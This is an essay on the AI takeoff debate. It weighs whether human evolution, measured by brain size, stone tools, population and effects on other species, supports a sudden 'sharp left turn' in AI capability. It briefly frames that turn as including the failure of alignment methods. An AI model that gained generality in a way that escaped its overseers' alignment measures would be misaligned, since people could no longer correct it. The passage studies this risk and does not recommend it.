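Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argues that these exceptions restore the analogy. He compares AI systems that do AI research to people working out how to teach one another, and AI systems that gather training data to people creating material to teach their children. Pope attributes the human jump to those human activities. Mowshowitz also argues that the inner process doesn't need to have a billion times as much optimisation as the outer one, only to be better at the things that matter.

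He adds that a takeoff spread over several years would still be abrupt by historical standards, since farming societies lasted for millennia before industry and industrial societies for centuries before the information age. Pope replies to Mowshowitz that this confuses a fast takeoff with a sharp left turn, which also requires a sudden increase in generality and the failure of existing alignment methods. Pope reads Soares fairly, but he concedes much of the argument about speed. People who want time to prepare have reason to worry about a takeoff of a few years, whatever its cause.

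They also disagree about what counts as evidence. Pope imagines a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. He says other carmakers can learn nothing from this about how to make their own cars safe. Mowshowitz answers that if such a company had come to dominate the market, we would have learned something important about whether companies notice obvious dangers. He argues similarly that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible, we would surely be less worried about AI. He concludes that the history we observe should make us more worried.

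Pope answers in terms of probability. Suppose some general feature of powerful learning processes makes sudden jumps likely. Soares's argument assumes that a human jump would almost certainly happen if this feature exists, and almost certainly wouldn't if it doesn't. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain either way, because culture was enough to cause it. The likelihood ratio (how much more probable the jump is if the feature exists than if it doesn't) is then about one, so the jump should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the feature exists.

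The result depends on how sure one is that culture was enough. Someone who gives the general feature a 20 per cent chance, and thinks culture had an 80 per cent chance of causing the jump without it, should raise that 20 per cent to only 24. Someone with the same starting point who gives culture a 10 per cent chance should raise it to 71. Both calculations assume that the general feature would have made a jump certain. Mowshowitz accepts that if the mechanism made the human outcome inevitable, people should discuss the mechanism instead of citing the outcome. But he says most people wouldn't find the mechanism obvious if they hadn't seen the outcome.

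I think Pope has the better of this exchange on method, but his conclusion needs more confidence about human history than the evidence allows.

 The weak point is the biology.

### Did animals lose what they learned?

Several readers of Pope's essay objected that animals do pass on what they learn. Young animals copy their parents, and some parents teach. About a tenth of the neurons in certain regions of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which might help with imitation. If passing on learning was as valuable as Pope says, and evolution had already found ways to do it, it is puzzling that so many species made so little use of them.

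One reply is that animals pass on skills without improving them. A young lion can learn to hunt by watching, but each generation of lions learns roughly what the last one knew. Pope's claim then becomes that only humans add to what they inherit. This version is more accurate, but it changes the explanation. Humans may have differed from other animals more in whether their knowledge accumulated than in how much of it they could pass on, and Lewis and Laland's simulations suggest that accumulation can have a threshold.

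A critic of Pope illustrates the difference with an imaginary spell, a particular string of 128 bits that gives anyone who repeats it 50 per cent more children. Our ancestors might have been able to copy such a string long before anyone came across it, and everything would have changed when someone did. If culture began with a lucky discovery like this, AI might make one too. The critic claims only that we know too little about the origin of culture to rule this out.

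Byrnes makes a related objection in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He says progress in science or culture requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope shows that AI models already absorb ideas in large quantities, but says much less about selecting and building. An AI that could also select good ideas and build on them might go far beyond existing human knowledge, so gaining those abilities could still cause a jump.

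### Byrnes's two positions

Byrnes rejects evolution as a model of how people will build AI, but he expects an even sharper takeoff than many people who use the analogy do.

In Byrnes's 2021 essay, the evolution analogy has three parts. An automated outer search finds an inner program, the search does most of the design work, and the inner program is intelligent without further help from the search. He expects at least one of these to be false. Engineers didn't invent aeroplanes by breeding flying machines, and people wrote all the well-known learning algorithms, leaving at most a few settings for a computer to tune.

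Running time is another reason. Automated search works well for programs that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write, such as the rules for recognising a truck in a photograph. Learning algorithms, however, run slowly and rest on fairly simple principles. If each candidate needs a year to learn about the world, a decade of sequential search gives only ten results. Programmers would study each result and redesign the program themselves rather than wait for blind trial and error to work.

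Byrnes writes that the analogy might work in one case, if gradient descent produces a model that starts with a great deal of knowledge and can keep extending it without further adjustment. He thought this unlikely in 2021, partly because training that rewards correct answers favors storing those answers over learning how to find them. He called this probably the weakest step in that part of his argument.

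In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes instead argues from the human brain that intelligence has a fairly simple core that today's language models lack. ("Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly becoming far more capable than people.) He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a mostly uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a small genome, little of which changed after the split from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets.

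He expects researchers to discover this kind of algorithm eventually. He guesses that once it can do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take a further 0 to 30 person-years of research. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. This might take two years at most, or a single training run might be enough. Human-level AI of this kind might need only about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card.

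These positions are consistent. Evolution can be a poor guide to how engineers work even though its product proves that a certain kind of algorithm exists. But that proof doesn't show how quickly such an algorithm will improve. Byrnes expects so little further research mainly because he believes the core of intelligence is simple. He also supports this expectation by contrasting brain-like AI with language models. In his view, language models became useful early by imitating human writing, but this makes it unclear how they could go far beyond human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself. He compares it with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but little more to go well past it.

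Christiano's view suggests that developers would first use speed, scale and copying to make a crude version useful. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs some obstacle that lets the system do impressive work but takes years to remove, and he can't think of one. A reader who expects a takeoff of six months to a few years suggests computing power as the obstacle, since it has been a major driver of progress in machine learning. Byrnes's estimate depends on the new algorithm needing very little computing power. He also assumes that language models won't reach superintelligence first. If they do, his forecast of a sudden change of method may never be tested.

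### Reinforcement learning, memory and AI-run research

Reinforcement learning has made it more natural to compare gradient descent with evolution. A model now reasons at length before it answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to success. Such reasoning is closer to an inner process than predicting the next fragment of text is. But gradient descent saves some of what worked after every batch of attempts, so this kind of training doesn't build up the huge store of unused learning that Pope's explanation requires.

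In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope describes how a model can improve without new human examples. It produces many answers, a scorer picks the best, and the model trains on those and repeats the process. This works for as long as the scorer can recognise better answers. The rules of chess always determine the winner, and software can check a mathematical proof, but there is no comparably reliable way to tell which of two military strategies is better. Pope therefore expects self-improvement to go much further in some fields than in others.

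Byrnes thinks this underestimates judgement. Mathematicians managed for centuries without proof-checking software because they could tell whether an idea made sense, and they got better at it with practice. An AI with similar judgement could make progress in law or strategy too, often without new data.

Long-term memory could be a more serious problem for Pope's argument. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares current models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes. A model may work out something new in a conversation, but its underlying numbers don't change, so the discovery is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. Losing discoveries this way is much closer to the animal pattern than training is.

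How much more AI could learn with better memory depends on how that memory works. If a model handles as much text in a month of use as it did in training, saving all of it would add the equivalent of one training run a month, which is a lot but far less than a billionfold increase. Merging what many copies have learned could add much more. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* imagines billions of human-like AIs that can copy and combine everything they learn, and expects this within a decade or two. If a million copies each worked for a year and shared their experience perfectly, every copy would end the year with a million years of experience, which is far beyond anything human culture has achieved.

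Much of that experience might be repetitive, and the copies would first have to learn from their work as well as people do. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that notes and longer conversations won't achieve this, just as no set of notes could replace the twenty years a 15-year-old would need to become a world expert. A reader points to a system Sakana AI released in February 2026, which almost instantly turns a document into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes replies that this isn't what he means, because real learning includes developing new ways of understanding the world.

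Even if such learning becomes possible, it need not arrive suddenly. When Byrnes raised the possibility in response to Pope's essay, another commenter expected that early versions would work badly and be less efficient than training on human text, and that developers would adopt them gradually as they improved. This is Christiano's argument again, and it is plausible as long as a crude version is worth using. A threshold like the one in Lewis and Laland's model would make it less plausible, because an AI that forgot or corrupted slightly too much of what it learned might gain almost nothing from its experience.

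AI-run research changes the comparison more deeply, because it lets AI systems redesign the process that produces them. People improved their teaching and their tools, but they couldn't redesign their own brains. Mowshowitz's comparison with human culture therefore fits AI systems that prepare better training data, but not systems that invent better learning algorithms. How quickly research on learning algorithms speeds up will depend on how much each improvement helps find the next and how much computing power the experiments need. Human evolution offers at most indirect evidence about the first factor and none about the second.

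## Which measure of human origins shows a jump

Whether human origins contain a jump depends on the measure. Brain volume a little more than tripled over nearly four million years. Stone tools became more elaborate over a similar period, perhaps faster towards the end. The human population and its effects on other species stayed small for almost all of that time and then rose sharply. People who cite the human case as a precedent for AI often have only one of these measures in mind.

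### Brain size

A jump in brain size would look like a long stretch of little change followed by a rapid rise. Gould and Eldredge expected this pattern, which they called punctuated equilibrium, because they thought species change mainly when new ones split off. Du, Zipkin and colleagues tested the idea in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (2018), using skulls between 3.2 million and 500,000 years old. The sample was 94 skulls from 13 species, according to Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*.

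The researchers grouped the skulls into 200,000-year intervals and fitted six models to the average brain sizes. In three of the models, brain size drifted at random, rose steadily or stayed the same throughout. In the other three, it stayed the same for a while and then moved to a new level, began to drift or began to rise. The model with a steady rise throughout fitted best by far.

Average hominin brain size can rise because existing lineages evolve larger brains, because a large-brained species appears, or because a small-brained one dies out. Du and colleagues separated these effects by following each lineage from one time interval to the next. Growth within lineages made up 88 per cent of the increase if they recognised few species, and 64 per cent if they recognised many. The arrival of larger-brained species of *Homo* and the loss of smaller-brained relatives made up the rest. Most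 of the growth therefore happened within lineages, which weakens the objection that the trend is poor evidence about selection within populations.

*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from 285 skulls, using a method that allows for body size. The result held when the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different family trees, dates and body weights. Brains grew relative to bodies within species, faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. The main weakness is that 184 of the skulls had no body-weight estimate of their own, so the researchers drew one from the range for the species. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) also found that brain growth relative to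 body size accelerated towards *Homo sapiens*.

Other researchers see pauses in the growth of brain size over human evolution. Tattersall argues that brain size often stayed the same for long periods, sometimes across the whole Old World. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) combined 14 earlier datasets into one series of 233 skulls and found four phases. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 700,000 years ago, and then grew until the end of the Ice Age.

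These phases depend on the length of the time intervals. Gingerich used intervals of 100,000 years because that is roughly the precision of the fossils' dates. With intervals of 50,000 years, the two periods of growth are indistinguishable from random drift. With intervals of 200,000 years, the growth looks directed again and the pauses look like drift. A single line through all the data shows continuous growth. So people studying the same skulls can disagree about whether brains grew smoothly simply because they chose different intervals.

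Whichever description is right, the overall pace was slow. Brain volume rose from 446 ml in *Australopithecus afarensis* to 1,499 ml in late Ice Age *Homo sapiens* over about 3.9 million years. That is 1.75 doublings, or one every 2.2 million years. Gingerich's series starts later and gives a rise of 0.416 natural-log units per million years, for a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.416, or about 1.7 million years.

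Du and colleagues also estimated how fast brains would have grown under selection of ordinary strength. They combined a typical strength of selection, drawn from studies of many species, with an estimate of how readily human brain size responds to selection. This gives an increase of only 0.0017 per cent per generation. Over the 11,110 generations in 300,000 years, that compounds to about 20 per cent, or a doubling every 1.1 million years. Brains in hominin lineages grew faster than that only between 1.7 and 1.4 million years ago.

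Selection therefore probably didn't favour larger brains at ordinary strength the whole time. Du and colleagues suggest that brain size increased in bursts separated by periods of no change, all too short to see in the fossils. Gingerich's figures also suggest that the increase wasn't steady. Brain size increased by about 13 standard deviations in total (a standard deviation measures how much individuals of one species differ). He estimates that it typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, up or down. If every change had been an increase, the whole expansion would have taken 87 generations, or about 2,200 years. No population could keep that up, and some of the apparent short-term change must come from differences between individual skulls. But the expansion took three million years, so most short-term changes must have cancelled out.

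Yudkowsky's argument uses the time between stages of human evolution to estimate how hard it was for selection to produce each improvement. If brains were not growing for much of that time, the time may be better evidence of when a larger brain's benefits outweighed its drawbacks than of how hard it was to produce one.

The fossils also can't rule out a short jump. A spurt of growth that lasted 20,000 years could easily fall between two well-dated skulls, and a change in the brain's wiring might not affect its volume. Not every lineage followed the trend. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a brain volume of only 465 to 610 ml for *Homo naledi*, a South African species that lived at the same time as Neanderthals.

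Even this slow growth counts as a jump compared with an older trend. In Hanson's data, the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years before humans appeared. At that rate, 1.75 doublings would have taken 60 million years, but hominin brains grew that much in four million. That would count as a large discontinuity under AI Impacts' test. But *Homo sapiens* shows no comparable break from the hominins' own trend.

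### Stone tools

Tools are more direct evidence of what hominins could do. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) measured how complicated tools were by counting the steps needed to make them. For example, striking the stone with a hammer is one step, and turning it to strike from another side is a second. According to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*, the researchers compared 62 sequences of steps from 57 sites.

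*ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) describes how researchers estimated how complicated a tool could be without cumulative culture. They looked at tools that other primates make, tools that inexperienced people made in experiments, and the results of chipping stones at random. These took between one and six steps.

Before 1.8 million years ago, hominins' toolmaking sequences had two to four steps. From then until 600,000 years ago they had four to seven, and afterwards they had five to eighteen. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. That may be before the Neanderthal and modern human lineages split, and it is long before farming began.

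The date is less certain than it sounds. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), an earlier dissertation on much the same question, put the change at about 1.8 million years ago. A site from that time has evidence of a seven-step sequence, one more than the six steps some chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo use to make and maintain a brush-tipped stick for catching termites. The 2024 paper instead dates the change to when tools became significantly more complicated than one would expect without cumulative culture. The choice of how much weight to give a single step can therefore move the estimated origin of cumulative culture by more than a million years.

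Uneven sampling is a bigger problem. The dissertation covers 12 sequences older than 770,000 years and 44 younger ones. With more sites, archaeologists are more likely to find an unusually elaborate tool, so complexity could appear to increase even if nothing had changed. Paige fitted a model in which new levels of complexity begin to appear faster after a single date. On the original data, that date fell between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. He then allowed for errors in dating and counting, and kept only about three of the younger sequences to match the sparse sampling of the older period. With those changes, the date could fall almost anywhere in the last 3.4 million years.

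Paige also counted how many of 21 toolmaking techniques appeared at each of 1,195 sites. The typical number rose from three before 800,000 years ago to five after about 770,000 years ago, and to eight after the Ice Age ended. On this measure, even the original data showed no clear date when the increase sped up. So whether there was a turning point depends on which of two reasonable measures of the same technology is used.

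Neither measure has an obvious scale. The longest sequence, for a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago, has 19 steps according to Scientific American, while the sequence for a sharpened flake made in Ethiopia 2.6 million years ago has three. The blade's sequence has about six times as many steps, but it was probably far more than six times as hard to discover. If a toolmaker had two options at every step, there would be 8 possible three-step sequences and 524,288 possible nineteen-step ones. A modest increase on one scale can be a huge one on another, and we can't determine from the tools which scale to use. *Complexity and technological evolution* expresses doubt that any existing dataset properly tests whether technology becomes more complex over time.

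### The supposed revolution 50,000 years ago

Archaeologists used to think that modern behaviour appeared suddenly between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, with art, ornaments and finer tools arriving almost together. Some proposed that a change in the brain, perhaps one that made language possible, caused it. Yudkowsky relied on this view in 2008 when he cited the sudden sophistication of human artefacts as a sign that general intelligence might have a threshold.

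McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argue that the change looked sudden because researchers paid too much attention to Europe. Many of the supposedly new behaviours, including long-distance trade, bone tools, fishing and the use of pigments, appear in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. They appear at different places and times, so people seem to have accumulated them gradually. McBrearty and Brooks trace the start of this process to between 300,000 and 250,000 years ago.

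Supporters of a late change have demanded better evidence for earlier modern behaviour. According to a passage in an MIT OpenCourseWare reading list, fully modern behaviour appeared in Africa roughly 50,000 years ago, and earlier examples of art should count only if they include fairly large numbers of clearly patterned objects from deep, sealed layers. This standard is a sensible precaution against mistaking a scratched stone for art, but it also makes any rare or short-lived tradition look as though it never existed.

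More recent evidence makes a sudden revolution look less likely, but it doesn't support a smooth build-up. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African record region by region. Innovations appeared at different times in different places and lasted for different lengths of time, with long periods of little accumulation. They find no simple link between this pattern and a change in the brain. They think group size and the connections between groups had a large influence, and that people took many thousands of years to reach the critical mass needed for knowledge to accumulate reliably. This fits Hanson's account better than it fits the idea of a mental threshold.

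Comparing species doesn't reveal a threshold either. Paige found that six toolmaking sequences used by Neanderthals and their close relatives took 9 to 13 steps each, with a median of 10.5. Eleven sequences used by modern humans before the end of the Ice Age took 7 to 15, with a median of 10. These samples are too small to rule out a real difference, but they show no sign of a large one.

All this evidence shows only that people could make an artefact by a certain date, and they may have been able to make it long before. Longrich points out in *When did humans evolve to become fully human?* that skulls and genes are evidence about brains while artefacts are evidence about culture, and that brains may have become modern first. The clearest proof that ability can come long before the artefacts is that people with much the same brains lived as foragers for nearly 300,000 years, then built cities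 and computers within the next 12,000.

Archaeologists also find only what survives. The oldest wooden spears that Paige mentions come from waterlogged sites in northern Europe, and similar ones could have existed earlier in Africa and rotted away. But decay can explain only so much. The archaeologist Steven Mithen, quoted by Stibbard-Hawkes, doubts that people who expressed themselves in tattoos and sand paintings would never have done so in bone or stone. Still, artefacts are a late and partial sign of ability, so a sudden change in them is weak evidence of a sudden change in minds.

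### Population

Population shows the clearest acceleration. In the figures Hanson uses, it grew from about 10,000 people two million years ago to 4 million when farming began, doubling every 230,000 years. It then grew to about 750 million by 1750, doubling roughly every 1,600 years. The fastest doubling so far took 37 years, from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 5 billion in 1987. The United Nations puts the population today at about 8.3 billion.

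If the human population had kept growing at the foragers' rate, the increase since farming began would have taken about 2.5 million years instead of 12,000. By AI Impacts' test, this jump is far larger than any recorded in a technology.

The early population figures are rough. Estimates for the period just before farming began range from about one million to ten million. The 10,000 figure comes from genetic differences between living people and reflects the number of breeding adults in an idealised population, so the real population was probably several times larger. But even a tenfold error wouldn't hide an increase of this size.

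The more serious problem is that population may be a poor measure of a species' abilities. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about whether a better mind should produce a larger population. Recent history supports Yudkowsky's doubts, because population growth has slowed from over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s to less than 1 per cent, while technology has kept advancing. People in rich countries mostly choose to have fewer children.

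### Effects on other species

People changed the living world well before they were numerous. Fifty thousand years ago there were more than 150 genera, or groups of closely related species, of animals weighing over 44 kg. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues estimated in 2004 that at least 97 of these had disappeared by 10,000 years ago. The losses were mildest in Africa, where the animals had long lived alongside hominins, and worst in Australia and the Americas, where they had not. Researchers still disagree about how much hunting and the changing climate each contributed.

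New Zealand is a clearer case. People settled there around AD 1300 and wiped out the moa, a group of large flightless birds, within about two centuries. The extinction looks sudden in the local record, but the hunters had no new mental abilities. They brought skills that their ancestors had developed elsewhere over a very long time. A change can therefore be abrupt for those who experience it even if the ability behind it grew slowly somewhere else.

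Humans' share of the total weight of mammals is easier to compare over time. In a 2018 census of life on Earth, Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that humans contain 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, livestock 0.1 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion. Humans therefore make up about 36 per cent of the total, and humans and livestock together about 96 per cent.

At the start of farming, 4 million people would have contained about 30,000 tonnes of carbon. Wild mammals contained perhaps 40 million tonnes before the great extinctions, so humans made up roughly 0.1 per cent of mammal biomass, or somewhat more if many of the large animals had already died out. That share has since risen around 400-fold. In recent centuries it has grown more slowly than the human population because livestock have multiplied too, and it can never exceed 100 per cent. It also doesn't measure some of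 the largest human effects, such as climate change.

### The four measures compared

| Measure | Start | End | Factor of change | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 446 ml, 3.9 million years ago | 1,499 ml, late Ice Age | 3.4 | about 1.1 million years |
| Steps in the longest toolmaking sequence | 2, 3.3 million years ago | 19, about 10,000 years ago | 9.5 | about 500,000 years |
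| Population | 10,000, two million years ago | 8.3 billion, today | 830,000 | 37 years |
| Human share of mammals' weight | about 0.1%, 12,000 years ago | 36%, today | about 400 | more than a century |

The true minimum doubling time for brains is somewhat below 1.1 million years, because hominin lineages exceeded that pace in a single interval. The doubling time for tools comes from Paige's data, in which the longest sequence grew from 9 steps about 500,000 years ago to 19 after the Ice Age. The doubling time for humans' share of mammals' weight is a rough estimate, based mainly on how quickly the population grew.

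Yudkowsky draws on both ends of the table, using brains to show that the biological change was small and gradual, and humanity's effects on the world to show that the gain was enormous. The jump comes from comparing the two, and neither the brain data nor the tool data contains a jump of that size. Hanson relies on population and economic output, so he sees farming and industry as changes comparable to the arrival of humans, though neither would show up in brain volume.

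Christiano's account predicts that the abilities behind technology improved slowly until selection began to favour them, and much faster afterwards. The acceleration in brain growth that Püschel and colleagues found fits this, as does the increase in toolmaking steps after 600,000 years ago. But Püschel and colleagues say their result also fits a feedback between brains and culture, in which each made the other more useful. Yudkowsky proposed a similar cascade in 2008, so the acceleration doesn't show which account is right.

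In AI, the nearest equivalent of brain volume is the size of a model or the computing power it uses. This is an input to ability, and a better design can get more from the same amount. Toolmaking corresponds to what a system can do on tests, and for AI benchmarks too, the choice of scale can create or remove a jump. Population corresponds to the number of copies running. Extinctions and the share of mammals' weight correspond to a system's effects on the world.

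Takeoff is about effects, so the measures of human origins that show a jump are the relevant ones for predicting what people would experience. But those jumps came very late. Almost 300,000 years passed between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first farms, so the record gives no example of a new ability transforming the world as soon as it appeared. The closest case is New Zealand, where people arrived with the ability already developed.

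### How a smooth cause produces an abrupt effect

Ability can grow slowly while its effects grow explosively, if the effects compound. Consider again the group whose stock of skills is multiplied by *f* + 0.07 each generation, where *f* is its copying accuracy. Suppose the group also invents one skill from scratch each generation, and its copying accuracy improves by one percentage point every 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years.

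| Generation | Copying accuracy | Skills in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 33 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 49 |
| 2,000 | 92% | 92 |
| 3,000 | 93% | 400 |
| 3,500 | 93.5% | 2,600 |
| 4,000 | 94% | 115,000 |

Copying accuracy improves at the same rate throughout, but the number of skills less than triples in the first 2,000 generations and then grows more than 1,200-fold in the next 2,000. When accuracy reaches 93 per cent, the multiplier reaches one, and from then on the number of skills grows by itself. A real group would run into limits on food and memory long before it had 115,000 skills. But the model shows why archaeologists could find a sharp change in culture without any sharp change in the people who produced it.

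Growth can become explosive even if nobody's ability changes at all. Suppose that every person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that each idea lets the land support proportionally more people. A population of *N* then grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so that

*dN/dt = kN²*, which gives *N* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)),

where *k* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Under ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, but here each one takes half as long as the last.

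In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot showed that a curve of almost exactly this shape fitted estimates of world population for the previous two thousand years. A simplified version is 180 billion divided by the number of years remaining until 2027. It gives 2.3 billion people for 1950, when there were 2.5 billion, and 0.8 billion for 1800, when there were about 1 billion. For the start of farming it gives 15 million, nearly four times Hanson's figure, and for two million years ago it gives 90,000, nine times his. These errors are tolerable for a formula that has only two adjustable numbers and covers two million years.

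On such a curve, farming and industry were stages of one process that had been speeding up all along, rather than separate jumps. Most of the 2.5-million-year discontinuity disappears, because the earlier trend already predicted faster growth. Hanson fits much the same history with distinct growth modes and sudden changes between them. The early data are too poor for us to choose confidently between the two descriptions.

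Growth of this kind can also end. Von Foerster and his colleagues' version of the curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, but the actual population fell below it decades earlier. Birth rates had begun to drop in the 1960s, because more ideas no longer meant more children. Extrapolating the curve from 1800 would have predicted the population well in 1950 but very badly today. A forecast of AI takeoff that relies on compounding could fail in the same way, since it has to assume that each gain will keep feeding into the next.

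## Whether general intelligence is one mechanism or many tools

If one mechanism underlies ability in every subject, improving it can raise ability in all of them at once. If ability instead comes from many specialised tools, each improvement helps in one area, and overall progress should come in many small steps. Yudkowsky and Hanson both based their forecasts partly on which of these they thought was true.

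If an AI works equally well in 100 fields, doubling its ability in one of them raises its average by 1 per cent, while doubling the power of a mechanism that all 100 share doubles the average. Human evolution is a precedent for the larger gain only if whatever changed in our ancestors was a mechanism shared by many abilities.

### Minds as sets of tools

A digging wasp measures the hole where it will put its larva and some prey. If it is interrupted partway through, it has to start again from the first step. The behaviour looks intelligent but works only as a fixed sequence for one problem. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor called mental devices of roughly this type "modules". They are fast and automatic, accept one narrow type of information, and are unaffected by knowledge elsewhere in the mind. Optical illusions are the usual example, because they persist even when people know they are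 illusions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, Fodor thought that modules handled perception and language, while later theorists argued that the whole mind consists of them. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, supplied much of the argument for the later view. An all-purpose reasoner would have to pick out what matters from a lot of information and then choose among a vast number of possible actions. Ten options at each of six steps make a million sequences, which is too many for an animal that has just seen a hawk to consider, but a mechanism with built-in assumptions about hawks could respond without considering them. Cosmides also proposed a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats, to explain why people do much better at a certain logic puzzle when it involves catching someone who has broken a social rule.

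Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, defend a looser definition of a module as any system with a specialised function. Modules in this sense may have little else in common, just as the liver and the skin are both specialised but otherwise very different. They may draw on information from all over the mind, and they may process things they didn't evolve for if those things arrive in the right form.

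This definition makes modules easier to defend but much less informative about takeoff. It covers even working memory, which has the specific function of holding information in mind for a few seconds. People use working memory for arithmetic, conversation and planning a route, so improving it would help with all three. The number of parts in a mind therefore matters less for predicting jumps than how many abilities depend on each part. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, want their field to give up the term "modularity" altogether.

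### Correlated abilities

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence for this pattern in people and other animals. In people, a single statistical factor, called *g*, typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in test scores. The rest is specific to single tasks or groups of similar ones. If the mind were a set of unrelated tools, people who did well on one test would be no more likely than anyone else to do well on another.

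Mice show a similar pattern. In tests of learning about smells, mazes and danger, a general factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation. It also predicts how well a mouse does on separate reasoning problems, such as working out by elimination what an unfamiliar object signals.

The evidence from chimpanzees is less consistent. A study of 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks found a general factor, and genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it. The results held up when researchers retested 86 of the animals two years later. But an analysis of similar tests on 106 other chimpanzees and 105 young children found no general factor in either group. Since a general factor is well established in people, its absence in the children suggests that the tests or the statistics may have failed to detect it in the chimpanzees too.

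Comparisons between species are more relevant to evolution. Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis of 24 groups of primates and nine types of problem, in which a single factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the species rankings. Follow-up work found that this factor rose with brain size. Another analysis used reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 species, and one factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation. But a study that gave 17 tasks to 99 animals from seven species found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest this was because the species were too alike and individual scores were too noisy. That is plausible, but explaining away negative results in this way makes a theory harder to test.

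Even a strong general factor doesn't prove a general mechanism exists. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that the factor is a statistical abstraction, not a trait evolution could act on. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* adds that *g* describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one mind is. Similarly, arm and leg lengths correlate because well-fed children grow longer arms and legs, but no single limb makes both long.

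The correlation might also develop during childhood. In a model that Burkart and colleagues discuss, mental abilities start out independent and then strengthen one another. A larger vocabulary makes reading easier, for example, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Tests would then show a general factor even though the mind began as separate tools. Improving one tool would still benefit the others, but it would take time.

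### An enlarged primate brain

Another way to look for a new mechanism is to compare what brains are made of. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of cells in a brain by dissolving the tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, staining them and counting a sample, since each cell has one nucleus. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reports that a human brain has as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. The cerebral cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but has only 19 per cent of its neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals.

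According to a chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), our advantage is that we have the largest brain of an efficient type, with 86 billion neurons. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, because the neurons are bigger too. In primates, the same increase in neurons makes the brain only 10 or 11 times as large. This may be why a capuchin monkey with a 52-gram brain behaves much more flexibly than a capybara, a giant rodent, with a 75-gram one.

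Her work also bears on Yudkowsky's question to Christiano about why elephants, with much larger brains than ours, aren't much cleverer. Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed her about an elephant brain whose neurons her team had counted, in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*. The brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but 98 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex was twice the size of ours but had only a third as many neurons. Her best guess is that the extra cerebellar neurons control the trunk, which fits Christiano's suggestion that elephants need much of their brain to control a large body.

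The elephant supports her theory less than it first appears to. She had predicted that its whole brain would have fewer neurons than ours, which was wrong. The count fits the narrower idea that the number of neurons in the cortex limits intelligence, which other researchers had proposed in 2005.

The human brain isn't an exact enlargement of another primate's brain either. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, in the same layers and with the same mix of cell types, but a greater number of distinct cortical areas. According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, the main sensory and motor areas are about the same size in humans and chimpanzees, while the association areas, which combine information from different sources, are disproportionately large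 in humans. Some connections involved in language are stronger in humans or unique to them. Herculano-Houzel sees no conflict between these differences and her findings, because parts of a brain can grow by different amounts while each keeps the usual primate relation between its size and its number of neurons.

Cell counts therefore favour the view that the human brain is an enlarged version of an old design rather than a new mechanism, but they can't show whether the growth or the rewiring mattered more. If the growth mattered more, that supports Christiano's argument that AI would pass through intermediate levels of capability.

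### What children have that apes lack

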